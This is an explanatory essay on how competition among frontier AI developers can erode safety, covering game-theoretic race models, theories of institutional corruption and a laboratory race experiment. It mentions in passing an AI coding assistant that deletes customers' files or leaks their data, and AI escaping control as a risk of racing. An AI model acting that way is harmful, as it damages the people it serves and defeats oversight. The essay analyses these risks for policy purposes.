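# How competition can corrupt the incentives of those who build and govern AI

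## What coordination failure and corruption mean here

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and many of the people who run them say that AI could end in disaster and that competition makes this more likely. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, among the signatories. In September Amodei called for a slowdown outright. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the call, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, but all three companies continued to develop AI.

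They say that none of them can stop first without falling behind. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In game theory, the situation they describe is a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than another they could reach together, but that none can escape by acting alone. The explanation may well be true, but it also lets the people who offer it warn of a danger while profiting from it. The suspicion that it is convenient for them belongs to the study of corruption.

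As of late 2026, the main frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Musk's xAI. Chinese developers are close behind, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outside evaluators such as METR test models. The governments of the United States and China promote the industry, buy from it and are responsible for restraining it. Every developer is an interested party, since what it says about racing or slowing down affects how customers, investors and regulators treat it. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July statement, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in front.

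### Externalities and collective action problems

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Faulty brakes can injure a carmaker's customers, and a reputation for them drives buyers away. But faulty brakes can also injure pedestrians, who aren't Volkswagen's customers and so can't respond by switching brands. A carmaker that answered only to its customers would therefore spend less on brakes than everyone on the road would want. Liability law and safety regulation exist partly to make the company bear the costs that fall on others.

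The three authors expected these corrections to be weaker for AI. Buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too widely spread for a court to hold one firm responsible. And a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, so a company has little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its own worth.

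Unlike an externality, which need not hurt the company that causes it, a collective action problem leaves the companies themselves worse off. All would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. Suppose one developer cuts its safety testing to release sooner. Its rivals are then less likely to release first, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products.

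Cooperation between companies is not good in itself, however. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers, but customers gain from it. If sellers solve the problem by fixing prices, customers pay more, which is why antitrust law forbids price fixing. A race that sacrifices safety is different because it harms outsiders as well as the competitors. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The answer they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

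### One game, with one payoff changed

Two invented companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by being careful and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 0 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so both rush and earn 2 when they could have earned 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Trust does not help, because a company certain that its rival will be careful still gains a point by rushing.

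The payoff for rushing alone could be 3 rather than 5, perhaps because a company that wins with an untested model also suffers in the accident that follows.

| Trust dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but it still does best to rush if its rival rushes. The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither company gains by changing its choice alone, and both companies prefer the one in which both are careful. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the second name to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

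Suppose A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*. Care then earns A an average of 4*p*, while rushing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so A expects to do better by being careful only when *p* is above two thirds. If A thinks the odds are even, it expects 2 from care and 2.5 from rushing, so it rushes, even though it likes mutual restraint best. If B reasons the same way, both rush, so a trust dilemma can have the same bad outcome as a prisoner's dilemma.

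The remedies still differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. If a regulator fined every company that rushed, a fine between 1 and 2 points would turn the first table into a trust dilemma, and a fine above 2 points would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. The trust dilemma needs no fine if inspections or other evidence can make each company more than two-thirds confident that the other will take care. Such assurance takes fewer resources than enforcement, but it works only if the companies believe the inspectors.

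Researchers disagree about which table describes AI. Axios's description, that a company slowing down alone risks defeat, fits both, because the careful company with a rushing rival earns 0 in each. The tables differ only in what a company gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason that if such a project carries a real chance of starting a war, escaping control or upending a state's own politics, each government would rather that neither built it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject that case. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices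 as stag hunts.

Nobody has measured the payoff that determines this, and it depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, mutual racing is the only one of the two patterns possible when the risk is low, while mutual racing and mutual restraint are both possible at intermediate risk. The players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A thinks a disaster is unlikely and puts that payoff at 5, while B puts it at 3. A will rush whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will rush too, so one player's optimism is enough to prevent mutual restraint.

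Askell and colleagues wrote the first extended account of responsible AI development as a collective action problem. All three listed their affiliation as OpenAI, which had a stake in the subject. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the game above. The examples come mostly from *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the summary OpenAI published alongside the paper.

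| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | The 4 for mutual care rises | Early safety norms prevent accidents and misuse |
| Low exposure | The 0 for being careful alone rises | EU rules required lead-free solder, so a rival that kept using lead cost the others little |
| Low advantage | The 5 for rushing alone falls | A maker that ignores the USB standard sells a plug that fits few devices |
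| Shared downside | The 2 for mutual rushing falls | After the Three Mile Island accident the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

In this account, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, which companies can do while still competing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's inspection body, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's comparable programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can back the Institute with sanctions. This is some evidence that assurance works best when enforcement is available if needed.

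The paper acknowledges that its model is simplified. In practice, companies choose how much care to take, and they meet repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Very rapid progress would weaken that threat, since there might be no later round to retaliate in. A company may also defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety.

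### Three senses of corruption

In its familiar sense, corruption means bribery and self-dealing, as when an official sells a favour or a tax commissioner moves public money into a private account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* treats bribery as one of many kinds of corruption and points out that corruption can be legal. Before 1977, for example, American companies could lawfully bribe foreigners to win contracts.

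Institutional corruption is harder to see than bribery. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea in the 1990s from the case of the Keating Five, five US senators who pressed a regulator on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had given money to their campaigns. The money did not go to the senators personally, and American senators are supposed to raise campaign funds and help constituents. At least some of the five seem to have lacked a bribe-taker's motives. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018), Thompson distinguishes institutional from individual corruption in three ways. The gain helps the official do the job instead of enriching them personally. The donor gets access more than a particular decision. And the exchange is corrupt because it tends to subvert the institution's proper procedures, whatever anyone intended.

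Simply banning the gain will not work, because the institution needs it. Campaigns need money, and auditors need fees. Thompson argues that an auditing firm should not depend exclusively on fees from the company whose books it checks, so reformers need to find other sources of money.

In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig defines institutional corruption as "a systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it, including by weakening public trust where the purpose depends on trust. He compares a corrupted institution to a compass that a nearby magnet pulls away from north. By "strategic" he means that somebody uses the influence to produce these effects. A company that lobbies its regulator fits this definition well, but a race between companies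 fits it poorly, because the pressure on each developer comes from rivals who are mostly trying to win and have no plan to corrupt anyone.

Both theories have critics. Lessig's test requires a purpose to deviate from, and people disagree about what companies are for. If a company exists only to enrich its shareholders, haste that enriches them is not corruption. If it has promised to put public safety first, that promise supplies the purpose the test needs. The philosopher Seumas Miller objects that harm counts as corruption only if someone foresaw it or could have avoided contributing to it. He would call slow damage that nobody intended or noticed "corrosion". Lessig does not use the word "corruption" as a verdict. Few people regret the *Washington Post*'s reporting on the Nixon presidency, but by his definition it corrupted that presidency because it made the administration less effective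 and less trusted.

Self-interest can also distort honest judgement, a process psychologists call motivated reasoning. It requires no bribe, and the person may be entirely sincere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". By September he was calling for a slowdown. A developer has an interest in believing that restraint is futile, and an outsider cannot tell from the argument alone how much that interest influenced it. The January argument may still have been right, and the later change may have been an honest response to new evidence.

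Distorted judgement also affects the game. A company that talks itself into underestimating the danger believes a payoff is 5 when it is really 3, and this error puts it in a prisoner's dilemma.

Here, "the corruption problem" mainly means lawful incentives that pull people and institutions away from the purpose they are meant to serve. This is close to Lessig's definition, but it doesn't require that anyone exert the pull on purpose. It covers sincere but self-serving belief as well as the narrow case of bribery. The term has no settled technical meaning, in AI policy or elsewhere, and Thompson doubts that corruption itself will ever have a completely settled definition.

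### From rivalry to the people who check

Corruption can itself be a coordination failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of companies bidding for government contracts where officials ignore any firm that does not pay a bribe. Firms that would rather not bribe choose to do so anyway, because an honest bidder would only lose the contract to a competitor that pays.

The same reasoning suggests how competition might corrupt the development of AI without bribery. Competition changes the rewards, so a company that spends an extra month on testing loses customers or its place in the race. The rewards then change what people do and, more slowly, what they believe about the risks. Neither step is certain. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but acknowledged research finding that late entrants to a market often do better. Where that is true, companies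 gain little by rushing, and competition puts less pressure on safety.

The last step concerns those who check the companies. Enforcement requires avoiding regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. Assurance requires evaluators whom rivals have reason to believe. If an evaluator depends on a developer for income or access to its models, a clean report raises a rival's confidence less, and in the second table both companies rush whenever that confidence is below two thirds. Governments also have a stake in the AI boom. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that those shares make up a record third of American wealth, so a federal official who slows the industry may also shrink voters' savings.

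## How a race lowers spending on safety

Real developers have more options than the two companies in the tables above, which could only be careful or rush. They decide how many months to test an AI system, how much computing power to give to safety research and how soon to release. Researchers have built mathematical models of these choices since at least 2013. In each of the main models below, rivalry can push developers into risks that they would avoid if they decided together, but when this happens and what would prevent it vary from model to model. The numbers in the models are illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones.

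### Trading safety for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

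A team earns 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team earns 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.2. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The weaker team will then choose a safety level just under 0.3 to beat that score, because an almost 30% chance that its AI works is better than the 0 it gets from losing. The stronger team can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3. It then scores 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity,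 up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the teams are closest in capability.

If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *es*. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. More enmity lowers safety because beating a rival is worth more. More teams lower it because each team is less likely to win anyway and so gives less weight to the risk it adds. A higher µ raises safety because differences in skill then matter more than cuts to safety.

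In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
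| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with the enmity between teams, the number of teams and, more surprisingly, how much teams know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

More teams and more knowledge do not always make the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can make the race safer. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

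The finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) made the outcome partly a matter of luck, and the finding then held only if a small lead still nearly guaranteed a win. Otherwise, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away, which leads both sides to relax, outweighed the harm of learning that it is close. The paper also let a losing team's carelessness add to the risk, since its AI can do damage too. This made races more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions, and partly because each team could rely on the other's precautions.

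### More firms and more money

In the 2013 model, a team gains speed just by dropping precautions. Companies more often have to divide a limited budget, since a chip that is training a stronger model cannot run safety experiments at the same time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival.

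If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI rather than gain. To use invented numbers, suppose AGI brings the winner 60 if it goes well, but has a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 30. With *N* equal firms, each has a 1 in *N* chance of winning, so each expects 48/*N* − 6. With four firms, each expects to gain 6, but with ten, each expects to lose 1.2. A firm that drops out of a race of ten has no chance at the prize and still suffers any disaster the other nine cause, so it expects to lose 6 and does better by staying in.

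Dziuda gives the same reasoning in a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Firms in a race they would rather not be in, she says, "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn of catastrophe while racing towards it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, which treats AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone. In the model's "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money.

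The explanation holds only if the race would continue much the same without the firm. In the example, leaving makes sense only if it cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to below 4%. A small developer could hardly achieve that, but a leading one might if its exit slowed its rivals or persuaded a government to act.

In this model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the critical market size. Above that size, they make it more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources in a market with few firms can let developers spend on safety as well as speed. A plausible reason for the difference is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, while a firm that expects to lose from it is racing mainly to avoid being beaten. If this is right, a government that rations computing power could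 make a race of many firms safer and a race of two or three more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four policies can help in some conditions: merging firms, regulating resources, helping firms bind themselves to caution, and entering the race with a cautious public project. Binding commitments work because rivals respond to a slower competitor by slowing down too. A cautious public project has a similar effect on private firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This has a drawback, since she also notes that competition often benefits consumers and spurs innovation.

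In the model, even a purely selfish firm can want regulation, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to cut safety. A company's public call for rules is therefore weak evidence that it cares about the public, although the rules might still be good.

### When firms would slow down by themselves

Real companies also watch each other and adjust. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, discussed earlier, each firm can choose any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm that races at full speed for a year gains one unit of capability. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a steady speed *g* that is slower than racing. Pacing means holding capability back so that safety can keep up. Two firms that pace at the threshold both advance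 at speed *g*.

Disaster cannot happen while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens if it has not happened already. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate *r*.

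Let *L* be a hazard rate that stays constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If two firms start level and exactly at the threshold, the value of each path to a firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is:

- Both pace for ever: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- Both race for ever: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + *L*)

If *r* = 0.10, α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and *g* = 0.4, profits grow by 2% a year when both firms pace and by 5% when both race. Pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard rate is 2% a year, but only 10 if it is 5%. The two are worth the same when the hazard rate is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 3% a year.

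Pacing also becomes possible as an equilibrium at that break-even point. Suppose one firm starts racing while its rival keeps pacing. The racing firm is now at the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both were racing. It also earns at least as much, because its rival can be no further ahead than in a joint race. By racing, each firm can therefore secure on its own at least the payoff of a joint race, so it will not keep pacing when pacing has a lower payoff.

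A hazard above 3% makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and its rival will race regardless. If the leader paces for a short while before racing again, it avoids a hazard of *L* for that time, but it ends up with less capability, which lowers its later profits by (1 − *g*)α for each unit of time it paced. Pacing against such a rival is worthwhile only if *L* is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 6% in the example. Joint pacing lowers each firm's later profits by less because the rival also holds back.

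| Hazard rate | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 3% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 3% to 6% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 6% a year | Pacing, but not racing by both firms whatever happens |

At 5% a year, both firms prefer pacing (12.5 against 10), but they can remain stuck in a race. This is the trust dilemma again, over time and with a choice of speeds. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that starts with a small lead. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the firm gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once.

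In the middle and upper regions, purely selfish firms can restrain themselves without a government, which is more hopeful than the usual account of a race. But in the pacing equilibrium the leader has to let its rival catch up, which is hard for a company whose value depends on being first. If the frontier starts far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach early.

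A hazard that seems low to the firms can still be high for society. In the example, two profit-maximising firms would race despite a 2% chance of disaster each year, which adds up to 33% over twenty years, because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted some of the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

If safety work progressed faster, with *g* at 0.7 instead of 0.4, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1.5% and 3%, and pacing would be possible even at a hazard of 2% a year. But *g* is fixed in this model, so the firms cannot raise it by spending more. The model therefore describes how a race leaves too little time for safety work, while the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describes how a race diverts money from it.

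Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Suppose a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, after a fixed lag. The firm can then race unseen during the lag and keep its lead even if the rival responds by racing. In the middle region of the table, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of up to 12.5 years at a hazard of 5%, about 2.2 years at 3.5%, and none at 3%. In the bottom region, pacing survives however long the lag is, because the danger alone sustains restraint.

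This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes races more dangerous. But in their 2013 model teams choose only once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond later, a firm has less reason to speed up suddenly if it knows its rival would soon notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could help rivals notice sooner. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help while companies can still react to each other than near the end of a close race, when it is more likely to do harm.

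### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies slower to release products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when to release a technology that might be unsafe. Each of two firms can release its product in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing and then decide whether to release. Releasing in the first period reveals for certain whether the product is safe, while testing may miss a fault. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period. Whichever firm releases first keeps more than half of the market later. Because many AI systems are built in similar ways, the two products may share a fault.

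Some invented numbers show how this becomes a race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. The whole market is worth 1 in each period. A firm that serves the whole market with an unsafe product pays 4.5 in damages, and two firms that share the market pay half of that each. Tests catch every fault, and a firm that releases first keeps 75% of the market in the second period. The expected profits over both periods are:

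| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| **A releases now** | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 |

An untested release loses 0.1 on average in the first period, so the firms would do best if both tested first. But each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with 0.35 instead of 0.40. The first mover's larger market share creates this prisoner's dilemma. If that share were 60%, a firm would lose slightly by releasing alone, and joint testing would become an equilibrium.

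Competition can also discourage firms from releasing when tests are poor. If tests reveal nothing, damages are 6.5 and the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market, that firm expects to lose 0.06, while a firm that waits to see whether its rival has an accident expects to gain 0.36. Neither goes first, although the two could have made 0.3 together by releasing.

Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when the risk that the technology is unsafe is moderate, and too late when it is higher. When the risk is very high, nobody releases early, with or without competition. A stronger first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely. So does greater similarity between the products, because a firm gains most from being early when both products turn out to be safe. Sometimes early release and joint testing are both equilibria, and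 firms release early only because they fear missing out.

"Too early" and "too late" here refer to the firms' combined profit. When a disaster would do great harm, society is generally better off if both firms wait, so a delay that costs them money can be good for everyone else. The three economists propose that a company pay for the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. If consumers gain 4 for every 1 the company earns, it should pay for a fifth of the harm. But even correct damages align only the firms' joint interest with the public's. Each firm still wants to be first, so the economists see a case for regulating releases directly, as the EU's AI Act does. Damages also work only if the company can pay them, which Askell and colleagues doubted for a catastrophe.

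How often firms rush depends on how large an advantage the first firm keeps. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large one. Users supply data that improve a model, developers use their best models to build the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch providers. They also cite economists who expect the data advantage to be weaker where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stop helping.

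### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A developer without competitors would still have some reason to hurry, since money earned sooner is worth more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this impatience from the effects of rivalry. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

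The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab to maximise the labs' joint value would cut capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

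To explain the difference, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff, before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points. For a racing lab it is about 8.3, which has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Percentage points per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting: profit is worth more if it comes sooner | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds | 0.50 |
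| Contest: a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

Gan's method largely guarantees that the contest will seem to explain nearly everything. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes that choice rational. The 7.5 is what remains after subtracting the other two reasons, impatience and shared danger. The calculation does show that, on these assumptions, those two reasons alone cannot account for such a fast race.

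The effect on the chance of catastrophe is a better guide to how much the contest matters, although the result depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the danger their own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% when full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest and the shared hazard also strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

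These proportions matter for policy because the two problems have different remedies. Making each lab responsible for all the damage it might cause would address the shared hazard but not the contest. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, both problems would disappear, since no lab could get ahead and each lab's work would raise the danger for all of them equally. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and their research also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

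One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab adopts the very low research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that rivals slow down when a firm commits itself to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

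Requiring more safety work can also speed up the race. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety spending rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but by less than it would if the race had not sped up. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan argues from the model's results that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

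The size of that response is doubtful. The labs in the model put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. They accept this only because the model leaves income from customers out of their decisions. A real company that stopped serving its customers would soon be unable to pay for its research. The direction of the effect may still be right, since a company that feels safer has more reason to hurry.

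### Safety that customers can see

Safety is often part of what customers pay for, though most of these models treat it purely as a cost. A business will drop a coding assistant that deletes its files or leaks its data, so a developer that prevents such failures gains sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is hard to separate from improvements in product quality, so fierce competition should encourage a good deal of investment in preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. Most of the people such research protects are not customers. The paper cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

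A race may change what companies spend their safety budgets on as well as how much they spend. Total safety spending is a poor test of whether competition does harm, because a developer could hire more safety staff every year and still neglect the dangers in its models if the new staff mostly fix faults that customers complain about.

Results also depend on how a model represents the market. In a model with one developer and one business, weak safety regulation could backfire. That effect did not appear in a later paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which included bargaining between the companies and had developers supply businesses that compete with one another.

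All of these models also assume that decision-makers calculate correctly and mostly agree about the danger. But people may give the danger little weight. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which reports an experiment with a simplified AI race, suggests that people's position in the race drives them to take risks.

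## Does competition make conduct worse? Experiments and measured industries

Models of racing show what calculating firms would do, but not whether real people and companies behave that way. The evidence on this comes from experiments in which people compete for small sums of money, and from industries where researchers could compare businesses with many rivals to those with few. Most of it suggests that competition makes conduct worse, but the effect ranges from barely detectable to very large.

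### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe an online game in which two strangers play rival technology companies. They analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes them 1.5. Two safe players earn 1 point each a round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share them.

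Unsafe moves put only the player who makes them at risk. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback rises with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. In the two riskier groups, then, both players do much better if both play safe. But a player can beat a rival who always plays safe by making just one unsafe move. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to 99.

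The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to affect how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. In both groups, 56% of moves were unsafe. The researchers then added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people do respond to risk, but other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The 10% group took part in a later wave, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

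Fernández Domingos and Han also searched the data for patterns they had not predicted, which gives weaker evidence than testing a prediction made in advance. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. A second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

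The finding in the paper's title has less support. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

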